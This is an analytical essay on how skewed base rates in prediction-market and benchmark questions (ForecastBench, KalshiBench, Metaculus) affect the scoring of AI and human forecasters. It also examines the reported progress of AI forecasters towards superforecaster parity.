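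The formula assumes that the event could happen at any time. It doesn't fit scheduled events such as elections, where the chance of a result is zero the week before and nearly 100% the week after. It also doesn't fit questions about where a constantly moving quantity will stand on a given date. A share price has a roughly even chance of being higher whether the date is next Friday or next month. Many of Kalshi's broad-based markets run for a day or less, yet 38% resolve Yes, because most of them are about price levels rather than rare events.

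Questions about politics are a better fit, and they also tend to run for a short time. Bartlett and O'Hara report a median duration of about 39 days (927 hours) for Kalshi's politics markets and 39 hours for its weather markets. An event that happens about once every three years has only a 3% chance of happening in 39 days.

Drawing a question set from questions that are already open leaves even less time for the events to happen. ForecastBench's software removes resolved questions from the pool each night. A one-year question on an event with λ = 0.3 starts with a 26% chance of Yes, but if it's still open with a month to go, the chance has fallen to 2.5%. Similar questions whose events have already happened are no longer in the pool.

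### One contest, many questions

Polymarket splits a question such as "Who will win the Super Bowl?" into a separate Yes/No question for each candidate. If exactly one of K candidates wins, 1/K of these questions resolve Yes, no matter how open the contest is.

*Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, an analysis of the exchange's blockchain records, covers 108,861 resolved Yes/No questions. Of these, 93,876 came from 13,160 contests with several candidates, an average of about seven questions per contest. If each contest had one winner, 86% of those questions would have resolved No.

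The other 14,985 questions stood alone. Even if all of them had resolved Yes, the Yes share for the whole sample would have been 25.9%, below the 26.2% on the copy of Polymarket's accuracy page. The two figures must therefore cover different sets of markets or count the contests differently. A platform's No share depends heavily on whether a seven-candidate race counts as one question or seven.

Splitting also produces many questions priced near zero. *Are prediction markets accurate?*, an online tracker, groups more than 7,600 resolved Polymarket predictions by price. Losing candidates fill the 0–5% group, while most groups in the middle of the range have fewer than 50 predictions each.

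Questions about the same contest aren't independent, because the announcement of a winner settles all of them. A forecaster who picks the right winner does well on every one, so counting them as separate successes overstates the evidence of skill. The status-quo answer can also differ from question to question. If a sitting president is re-elected, the question about the president resolves Yes and those about the challengers resolve No, and all of these are status-quo outcomes.

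Turning a numeric question into a ladder of thresholds has a less predictable effect. ClearMarket, a website that copies exchanges' contract terms, shows a Kalshi series on US consumer price inflation in August 2026. The contracts asked whether prices would rise by at least 0.1%, at least 0.2% and so on. Five of them had these prices:

| Monthly rise of at least | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% |
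| 0.2% | 68% |
| 0.3% | 61% |
| 0.4% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 35% |

The prices add up to 2.9, so traders expected slightly more than half of the five questions to resolve Yes. Higher thresholds would have made No answers more likely. When each question instead covers one of a series of non-overlapping ranges for a share index's closing value, only one can resolve Yes. Bartlett and O'Hara note that such range questions, on share indices and cryptocurrencies, make up most of Kalshi's broad-based markets.

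Combining questions, like splitting them, can raise the share of No answers. Half of each 1,000-question set that Karger and colleagues originally designed for AI models consisted of pairs of ordinary questions. For each pair, the model had to give separate probabilities that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. Exactly one of these four outcomes comes true, so three quarters of the answers to these questions were No. The human forecasters didn't get the combined questions.

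### Why platforms ask quick, measurable questions

An exchange needs a settlement that both sides of a bet will accept. Kalshi's inflation contracts specify the statistic, the agency that publishes it and the number of decimal places, and trading stops at 8:25 a.m. on the day of the release. Whether inflation will become a serious problem might matter more to a policymaker, but traders could argue about the answer forever. Metaculus doesn't have to pay out winnings, but it still asks question writers for absolute dates.

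Traders also have a financial reason to prefer early deadlines. On Kalshi, both sides put up the full amount they could lose, and the exchange holds it until the market settles. A No contract bought at 90 cents gains 10 cents if it wins, whether the question lasts a week or five years. After the one-week question, the trader can put the money into another bet. Unless the exchange pays enough interest, traders need a much better price to choose the five-year question.

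These preferences carry over to AI benchmarks that take questions from the exchanges. Karger and colleagues chose heavily traded market questions because such questions tend to be better written. This choice probably also favours the subjects and deadlines that traders like.

Even questions about war often have short deadlines. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) identified 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could help people monitor risks, including 199 conflict markets that resolve daily or weekly. A series of weekly markets on whether a ceasefire will collapse may resolve No dozens of times before one resolves Yes. A forecaster who always answered No would get nearly all of them right, even though together they cover a long period.

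Regulation may also limit which changes exchanges ask about. Bartlett and O'Hara note that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has the power, so far unused, to bar contracts on subjects such as terrorism, assassination and war. In 2026, Kalshi began scoring proposed markets for the risk of insider trading, and it gives higher scores when the outcome depends on one person. Resignations and surprise decisions often depend on one person, unlike the closing value of a share index. It isn't clear how many questions these rules have kept off the exchange.

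Researchers testing AI models also have reason to prefer questions that resolve soon. Paleka and colleagues point out that answers can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing new models. The alternative to such questions is a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened, but this introduces a different bias, towards change.

### Inside ForecastBench

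ForecastBench keeps a large bank of questions and draws each round's question set from it. Karger and colleagues give the contents of the bank at the time of their paper:

| Source | Type | Questions | Share of bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | market | 18 | 0.3% |
| Manifold | market | 405 | 6.3% |
| Metaculus | market | 722 | 11.2% |
| Polymarket | market | 915 | 14.2% |
| ACLED (conflicts and protests) | dataset | 3,220 | 50.0% |
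| DBnomics (data aggregator) | dataset | 52 | 0.8% |
| FRED (US economic data) | dataset | 166 | 2.6% |
| Wikipedia | dataset | 428 | 6.7% |
| Yahoo Finance | dataset | 509 | 7.9% |
| Total | | 6,435 | 100% |

ACLED supplied half the question bank but a smaller share of each question set, because the organisers aimed to draw equally from every source. For 500 ordinary questions from nine sources, that would be about 56 each, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative and DBnomics had too few questions to provide that many. Current rounds have 250 dataset questions, so an equal split among the five dataset sources would give ACLED 50, or a tenth of the full set.

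For dataset questions, the template determines which answer is correct if nothing changes. The question about a 10% rise in protests in Niger resolves No whether the number stays the same or falls by half, so a No doesn't always mean that nothing changed. The threshold is easier to reach in a country with few protests. One extra protest is enough if there were five this month, but it takes 30 more if there were 300.

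The question about Summer McIntosh's swimming record resolves Yes if nothing changes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a critique from April 2026, mentions European Central Bank interest rates, share prices and temperatures as typical subjects of dataset questions. An interest rate can stay the same for months, and if it does, "Will it be higher?" and "Will it be lower?" both resolve No. Share prices and temperatures almost always move, so the same questions about them have no status-quo outcome. A rule that always answers No would therefore do well on the interest-rate questions, badly on the record question and about as well as chance on the share-price questions.

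Many market questions have a price that already makes the outcome look almost certain. Dominus analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and found that half were on questions priced within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where forecasters who could see the price had little left to work out. This share counts forecasts, so questions that more systems answered carry more weight. It also combines prices near 0% with prices near 100%, so it doesn't give the base rate.

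Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as those about casualties in a continuing war or a commodity's price on a given date, closely resemble dataset questions. Splitting results into "market" and "dataset" therefore doesn't cleanly separate questions that require judgement from those that mainly require past data.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, also observes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-horizon and dataset questions. The dates support this observation, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison with AI. In July 2024, the superforecasters answered 90 market questions and 110 dataset questions. Dominus reports that only 57 of the market questions had resolved by August 2026. The three-year forecasts on the dataset questions don't resolve until July 2027, the five-year ones until 2029 and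 the ten-year ones until 2034.

This delay can make change look rarer than it will turn out to be. In a hypothetical set of "Will it happen by then?" questions about events with λ = 0.3, spread evenly over the eight horizons, only questions at the five horizons of up to a year would have resolved by August 2026. On average, 10% of those would have resolved Yes. Once all eight horizons are due, the expected share is 35%. ForecastBench's dataset questions take several forms, so these percentages aren't predictions for the benchmark.

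### What pushes towards Yes

Some ways of collecting questions have the opposite effect. As with the Moon-landing question, a question can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. If researchers collect questions that have already resolved, the ones that resolved before their deadline will usually have resolved Yes.

Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published test sets for AI forecasters. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 set used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could not resolve No until 2036, so a model can infer that the answer is Yes if it can tell that the test uses only resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set, and at least 10% of those in a set by Tao and colleagues,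 resolved early in this way.

Questions that resolve early tend to resolve in favour of change, which isn't always Yes. Another example is "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. By 2025 it could only have resolved No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that always answers Yes on questions with distant deadlines would get this one wrong, while one that always predicts change would get it right.

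A small proportion of long-running questions can noticeably alter the base rate. Suppose a platform opens 500 one-month questions and 500 ten-year questions on the same day, all about whether events with λ = 0.3 will happen. A researcher collects the resolved ones a year later:

| Questions | Yes | No | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month | 12 | 488 | 0 |
| Ten-year | 130 | 0 | 370 |
| Total | 142 | 488 | 370 |

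About 23% of the resolved questions are Yes, compared with 2.5% of the one-month questions alone. The resolved ten-year questions are all Yes because only the 26% whose events happened during the year have resolved, and the other 370 are still open.

Live benchmarks can have a milder version of this problem if they count only resolved questions. In the superforecasters' July 2024 round, 33 market questions were still open two years later. If a long-dated question about a possible change had already resolved by then, the change had probably happened. ForecastBench originally scored open questions against the latest crowd forecast, which kept in those where nothing had changed yet. But this also meant that forecasters earned part of their score for agreeing with the crowd rather than for being right.

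Paleka and colleagues recommend that backtests include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In the example, this would remove all the ten-year questions and stop models from inferring the answer from the date. The one-month questions would remain, and 97.5% of them resolved No.

Question sets written from past news articles can also over-represent events that occurred, because journalists report what happened far more often than what didn't.

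## What forecasters that never expect change actually earn

Rules that predict more of the same beat political experts long before anyone tested an AI model. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, collected experts' predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes his study as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting.

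### Experts against extrapolation

Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert spread ten points among them. *Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An expert who put seven points on the middle band was in effect giving it a 70% chance. If growth had recently been 2.5%, the no-change answer was the middle band, but for an economy growing at 6% it was the top one. To answer this question, a no-change forecaster needed to know only each country's recent growth rate.

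Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts were less accurate than simple algorithms that extended the recent past into the future, and far less accurate than statistical models that estimated how a quantity depends on its own past values and on other variables. The statistical models' results show that the no-change rule was a weak benchmark. Some changes were predictable from past data, but the experts did not predict them well enough to make up for their other errors.

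In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that on some categories of question experts have a hard time beating "minimalist benchmarks" such as extrapolation, and that on others they know less than they think. He doesn't conclude that experts are useless. Collins also mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Tetlock may have been too hard on them.

The choice of questions affects how well such rules do. In the US government competition that the Good Judgment Project won, the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If the true chances were spread evenly over that range, always forecasting 0% would have an expected Brier score of 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Even someone who knew the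 exact chance of every event would have an expected score of 0.197, only about a fifth better than always forecasting 50%.

### Reference forecasters on ForecastBench

*Foresight Arena* reports that Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 did not significantly beat even the weakest reference, a constant 50% forecast, on binary questions from a live tournament. A year later, Schoenegger and colleagues combined twelve models into a "silicon crowd" and could not statistically distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters over three months. Karger and colleagues point out that the tournament had few questions, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

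ForecastBench's leaderboard has a reference entry called the Imputed Forecaster, which forecasts 50% on every dataset question and repeats the crowd's forecast on every market question. The organisers fill in models' missing forecasts the same way. Karger and colleagues published the top 50 entries for three versions of the 2024 question set. Many entries are the same model with a different prompt or different information.

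| Questions | Brier score, dataset | Brier score, market | Overall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions that people also answered | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 | 43rd |
| The same 200 plus combined questions | 0.250 | 0.059 | 0.155 | 21st |
| Full set of 1,000 for AI models | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0.149 | 17th |

On the full set, the Imputed Forecaster beat 33 of the other 49 listed entries. This was entirely due to the market questions, which made up half the overall score. Its market scores were also inflated, because the benchmark at the time scored open questions against the crowd's latest forecast. On the dataset questions, where it was a true constant forecaster, every other listed entry beat it.

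A constant 50% is a poor choice for the combined questions, though. Only one of a pair's four combinations comes true, so giving each of them 25% scores 0.1875. The second row of the table covers 422 dataset forecasts on ordinary questions and 1,332 on combinations. Forecasting 50% on the ordinary questions and 25% on the combinations would have scored 0.203 on dataset questions without any knowledge of the subject. Superforecasters (0.091) and the general public (0.119) did much better than that, but GPT-4 with a bare prompt (0.213) and an ensemble of three leading models (about 0.24) did worse.

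In more recent results, models without the market price still do little better than a constant forecast on market questions. Dominus reports that, as of August 2026, the benchmark's own baseline models had a typical Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50%. (With the price in their prompts, they reached 68.1, still less than they would have got by copying it.) An Index of 51.5 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235. Always forecasting the base rate would beat that if fewer than 38% of the questions resolved Yes, which the counts from Polymarket and Kalshi suggest is likely for questions from exchanges. Always forecasting 0% would beat it only if fewer than 23.5% resolved Yes, which is less likely.

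### The base rate against five models

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on the Kalshi exchange. Nel gave five models 300 questions, with at most two from each recurring series. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 40% resolved Yes.

A constant forecast of 40% scores 0.24 on this set. Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, and Nel describes their probabilities as worse than uninformed guessing. GPT-5.2 did worse than always forecasting 0%, which scores 0.40. On accuracy, however, all five models beat always answering No.

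The prompt may explain why these results seem to contradict each other. Each model had to answer Yes or No, then give a confidence from 0 to 100 "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that answers No and is 90% sure should write 10. GPT-5.2 wrote a number above 50 on 299 of the 300 questions, but its published accuracy and error rates imply that it answered Yes only about 70 times. It was probably reporting confidence in its own answer, so its confident No answers were scored as confident Yes answers. Claude's numbers were consistent with its answers. It wrote a number above 50 on 123 questions and answered Yes on about 110.

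The averages in the published tables are enough to estimate the Brier scores under this other reading. The last column of the table below treats each number as confidence in the model's own answer, except that a number under 50 still counts as a low chance of Yes.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Published Brier score | Estimated score under the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.22 |
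| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| Always 40% | 60% | 0.240 | – |
| Always 0% | 60% | 0.400 | – |

If this reading is right, the constant forecaster beats two models instead of four and roughly ties with a third. The results are still embarrassingly close for the models. They had no web search, but they could read the question, while the constant forecaster uses only the overall share of Yes answers.

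The Yes rate differed widely between categories, such as 12.5% for the eight questions on financial markets and 60% for the 30 on companies. Giving every question the Yes rate of its category would have scored 0.224, just ahead of Claude's published score. More than half of the improvement over a single base rate is probably hindsight, because fitting 13 separate rates to 300 questions picks up chance differences between the categories.

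Base rates do much worse in *SocietyBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models forecast the development of social events. One of its two reference rules assigns each question the rate at which similar events have occurred in the material available to the forecaster. The other uses only the last seven days, so it assumes that recent patterns will continue. The two rules scored 53.8 and 54.2 for the quality of their probabilities, only about 4 points above the test's trivial reference. Every language model in the main comparison scored between 8 and 21 points higher than the rules. These points are on the benchmark's own scale and can't be converted directly into the Brier gaps on KalshiBench, but the results show that models can comfortably beat a no-change rule on some kinds of question.

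### Learning the base rate by recalibration

A forecaster doesn't have to predict No on purpose to benefit from a skewed set. Many developers adjust their bots' probabilities after the fact with logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling:

logit p′ = a · logit p + c

Here p is the original forecast, p′ is the adjusted one, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The developer chooses a and c to best fit questions that have already resolved. The number a moves forecasts away from 50% if it is greater than 1 and towards 50% if it is less than 1. The number c moves every forecast in the same direction.

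| Original forecast | Stretched only (a = 1.5, c = 0) | Shifted only (a = 1, c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

Suppose a bot gives 50% to every question. Its logit is always zero, so a has no effect. If 27% of the past questions resolved Yes, the best c is about −1, and the adjusted bot forecasts 27% every time. Its Brier score on similar questions falls from 0.25 to 0.197, although its forecasts still don't distinguish between questions.

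Metaculus tried this kind of recalibration on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The published figures don't separate the effect of a from that of the shift c, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the base rate. The shift could account for all of the gain on binary questions, since forecasts that are uniformly 13 percentage points too high worsen the Brier score by about 0.017 (0.13²). But adjusting a alone would also improve the scores of bots that are underconfident or overconfident.

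Even an estimate of *a* on its own wouldn't fully settle this, because both adjustments lower a forecast that is already below 50%, as the table shows. If most of a bot's forecasts are low, stretching them also means predicting less change. A clearer test would be to fit the adjustment on one set of questions and apply it to another with a different Yes rate. The know-nothing bot that was adjusted to forecast 27% would score 0.303 on an evenly split set, worse than if the developer had left it at 50%.

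Small adjustments like this can matter when two forecasters are close. In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested an AI system on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. It scored 0.0999 before recalibration and 0.0934 afterwards, while the human crowd scored 0.0952. The claim that the AI beat people therefore depended on recalibration, which the researchers applied only to the AI's forecasts. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, later reported that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

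### Do models lean towards Yes?

A downward shift improves forecasts most if models tend to overestimate the chance of Yes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a related tendency in 16 models using 60 invented scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. They asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, which should add up to 100. The score is

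P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

But the formula doesn't really measure optimism, because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A model gets +10 whether it gives 60% for success and 50% for failure or the reverse. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. That sounds optimistic, but the formula gives −15, which the paper would classify as pessimism. A positive score means the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. On a forecasting question about whether something will happen, this would be a lean towards Yes.

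The lean appears modest. GPT-5.4 scored 10, so its two probabilities were too high by 5 points each on average. An error of that size on every question would add 0.0025 to a Brier score, much less than the 0.016 that Metaculus gained, although Metaculus used different models on real questions. The lean also disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant base rate, because the models repeated it. A bot that looks up base rates or market prices before forecasting might therefore show little of it.

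Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, seems to influence the direction of the bias. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw and chat versions of the same models. From raw to chat, the score rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a single correction for "AI bias towards Yes" would help some models and harm others.

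Evidence from real questions, by contrast, suggests that models predict too little change. On KalshiBench, the five models answered Yes on roughly 70 to 110 of the 300 questions, although 120 resolved Yes. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance should answer No. In *SocietyBench*, the models' most common failure was to assume that the near future would continue the recent past. A model can overestimate the probability of an invented event with no history and also underestimate the probability of change in a situation it has just read about.

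### A bot that always buys No

Betting against a market is a harder test for a no-change forecaster, because the price already reflects how unlikely change is. A No share pays $1 if it wins, so its expected profit before fees is the probability of No minus the price paid.

In April 2026, Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released a bot called Nothing Ever Happens that buys No on non-sports Polymarket questions. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that Crispin promoted it with the question "Why predict the future when 73.4% of all Polymarkets resolve as No?" He also warned people not to expect profits. After his post spread widely, he explained that the bot has to buy below 73 cents in the long run, that its price cap is 65 cents, and that it looks for new questions where No costs closer to 50 cents.

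Across all of Polymarket's questions, 73.3% resolved No, but that includes the many on which No costs 95 cents or more. The bot pays no more than 65 cents, so it bets only on questions to which traders give at least a 35% chance of Yes. If those prices are accurate, no more than 65% of these questions will resolve No, and the bot will break even before fees. It can make money only if traders overestimate the chance of change on the questions it bets on. If 73.3% of those questions resolved No, it would make an average of 8.3 cents on each share bought at 65 cents, but it would lose 1.7 cents per share if it paid 75 cents.

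How much the bot earns depends on the market. The analysis of Polymarket's blockchain records mentioned earlier found that prices on its Yes/No questions were accurate on average, which leaves little for the bot to earn. The bot could do better in Kalshi's single-name markets, where Bartlett and O'Hara found that traders overpay for Yes. If its purchases there resolved Yes 28% of the time, the rate they found for mid-priced contracts, it would make an average of about 7 cents on each No share bought at 65 cents. In the broad-based markets, a bot buying No at 50 cents would make nothing on average.

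No published record shows what the bot has earned. Protos' headline says its creator keeps losing money, but the article gives no amount, and the $2,859 portfolio in Crispin's screenshot was mostly for demonstration. The article also cites an analysis of 2.5 million wallets which found that 84.1% had lost money, but this doesn't support its claim that always betting No does better than most Polymarket users. A trader can win three bets out of four and still lose money by paying 80 cents for each.

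Polymarket also sells bets that none of a list of unlikely events will happen. In the 2026 edition, "Nothing" was priced at 56%, which is about the chance that none of ten independent events happens if each has a 5.6% probability. At least one event happened on each of two earlier lists, one about Jerome Powell and one about US military strikes. A forecaster can be right to expect no change on each question separately but wrong to expect none all year.

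### Trading profit as a test of skill

Researchers can also run this test without placing bets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) did so with forecasts of the 2024 US elections. For each forecaster, the study simulated a trader who bought one Kalshi contract a day in each contest, on whichever side was underpriced according to the forecaster's probabilities. A positive return per dollar would mean the forecaster had beaten Kalshi.

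Betting at market prices rewards a no-change forecaster very differently than a Brier score does. Suppose No costs 90 cents. Someone who forecasts a 5% chance of change buys No, and someone who forecasts 15% buys Yes. Both think change is unlikely, and both get a good Brier score if nothing happens, but only the first makes money. A forecaster who agrees with the price places no bet and earns nothing.

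Kalshi's prices are harder to beat in some races than in others. They were more accurate than every poll-based model in the state presidential and Senate races. The markets on House districts were open for only six days and attracted little trading, which hurt their accuracy, so beating them is less impressive than beating the presidential market. The daily bets on one contest also win or lose together. A forecaster who favoured the right candidate in one state throughout the last 30 days of the campaign would have 30 winning contracts from what may have been a single good judgement.

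The Hindustan Times reports that the Kalshi portfolio of FutureSearch, an AI forecasting startup, had grown by 6% from $100,000 since June 2026. It also reports that a developer at Preseen, another forecasting startup, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The article doesn't say who supplied these figures or whether anyone had checked them.

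A 6% gain over a few months is weak evidence on its own. A trader with no skill who makes 100 independent bets of $1,000 each at fair even odds will gain $6,000 or more about three times in ten. FutureSearch's result could be much stronger evidence than that, or even weaker, depending on how many separate bets it made and at what prices.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the Preseen developer's gain, which multiplied the original stake about 55,000 times. At fair prices, no strategy has more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But people heard about this trader because of the result. If as many people as there were wallets in the Polymarket analysis had tried the same thing at fair prices, up to 45 would have succeeded by luck. Preseen itself finished outside the top five in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where bots took first, second and fifth place.

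## How AI forecasters rank on different types of question

An overall score doesn't show whether a forecaster does well on only one kind of question. ForecastBench publishes separate scores for market and dataset questions, and Metaculus has split some of its results into binary, numeric and multiple-choice questions. On both platforms, the best AI systems came very close to the best human forecasters during 2026. They caught up on some types of question before others, which explains only part of the disagreement about when AI reached human level.

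### Market and dataset questions on ForecastBench

In April 2026, superforecasters led on both types of question. On market questions, Good Judgment reported a Brier Index of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's squared error was about 50% larger.

In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, where the organisers rank new entrants on dataset questions alone. By 13 April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters. Good Judgment attributed the brief lead to noise in a small sample.

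According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the British startup Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so.

| 2026 | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| April | Superforecasters lead, 80.3 to 75.8 | Superforecasters lead; one DeepMind model is above them on the preliminary board |
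| May | – | AI systems match superforecasters |
| July | Cassi's system and one anonymous entry rank above superforecasters | 17 submissions rank above superforecasters on the preliminary board |

The leaderboard updates nightly, as Dominus notes, so April and July scores come from different sets of resolved questions. But the Institute would expect the order in which AI caught up, because it thinks language models may have an advantage on dataset questions. Those questions involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

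An increase from one submission to 17 is harder to attribute to chance than the brief lead in March. But the 17 results aren't independent. Three came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 are compared with the same estimate of the superforecasters' skill. If that estimate is slightly too low, many systems will rank above it at once.

The Institute bases its claim of parity on a statistical test of the overall scores. The test's p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but that doesn't prove the forecasters are equally good. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, so the test could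 easily miss a moderate gap. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and that they may shift as more questions resolve.

### The argument over parity

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, replies to the July announcement. It mainly objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since then. ForecastBench compares the two groups using its estimates of how hard each question was.

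The Institute accepts that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. For autumn 2026, it planned to run a new superforecaster round, update the dataset questions and introduce a format in which forecasters give quantiles (values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below). It isn't clear whether the new round has taken place. If it hasn't, there is no live contest between current AI systems and superforecasters on the same ForecastBench questions.

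A new round would update the human forecasts, but it might not change the conditions under which people make them. Good Judgment says that the 2024 participants answered many questions under severe time pressure, averaging about eight forecasters per question. Its clients usually get at least 16 forecasters, who work as a team and update their forecasts as news arrives. It also cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. Cassi's system, by contrast, does something like teamwork. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models, and another model then reviews their reasoning. Even if the July result is right, a well-organised human team might still be ahead.

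Good Judgment also argues that dataset questions suit machines, and that developers can now prepare for them because the templates and data sources are public. The superforecasters could not prepare this way in 2024. The Institute largely agrees that machines have an advantage on dataset questions, so it considers Cassi's lead on market questions significant.

But Good Judgment doesn't think the market questions are a clean test either. The Institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that sports databases and climate records can settle both. Data that can settle a question may still be little help in forecasting it, so this objection is stronger for the climate question than for the football one. Past temperatures help a lot in forecasting the next one,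 but goal records are little help in predicting how long two ageing players will stay on the pitch.

Good Judgment also suspects that the top systems rely on market prices, which would make it hard to tell how much of a system's score on market questions comes from its own forecasting. The Institute's data can't show whether they do, and Good Judgment offers no direct evidence about Cassi's system.

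Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, whose Pro Forecasters had led AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That fairly describes the results up to mid-2025, but the two later comparisons were much closer.

### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus has compared a team of bots with a team of Pros six times. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the method for the spring 2026 season. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots it picked. On each binary question, it took each team's median forecast and calculated the bot team's peer score against the Pro team. This score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. Zero is a tie, and a negative average means that the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 50% to the outcome that occurred,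 a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it about 49.4%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (implied) |

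The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval follows from the p-value of 0.935. The Pros have finished ahead every time, but their lead in the two 2026 seasons could easily have been due to chance. The summer result is consistent with a real gap of several points in either direction, so it doesn't prove a tie.

The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although both comparisons had just under 100 questions. This implies that the standard deviation of scores on individual questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. Better bots would cause this drop, because their forecasts would be closer to the Pros'. A quieter set of questions could also cause it, and would shrink the average gap without any improvement in the bots. The summer result makes the second explanation less likely, because the gap stayed close to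 zero even though the interval widened again. If the number of questions was similar, the wider interval suggests more disagreement.

Individual Pros do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts seems to help bots more than Pros. In spring, the highest-ranked bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. One possible reason is that the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so their errors were probably more alike and averaging cancelled fewer of them. But adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

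### Binary, numeric and multiple-choice questions

Wilson also compares the teams by question format:

| Format | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 | 27 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 |

In spring 2026, the bots trailed the Pros on binary questions and led them on numeric ones. Two thirds of the binary questions in the full tournament resolved No. This is weak evidence against the idea that a skewed question set inflates bots' scores more than those of good human forecasters. If the bots had kept up with the Pros mainly by leaning towards No, they should have compared best on binary questions, because numeric questions can't resolve No.

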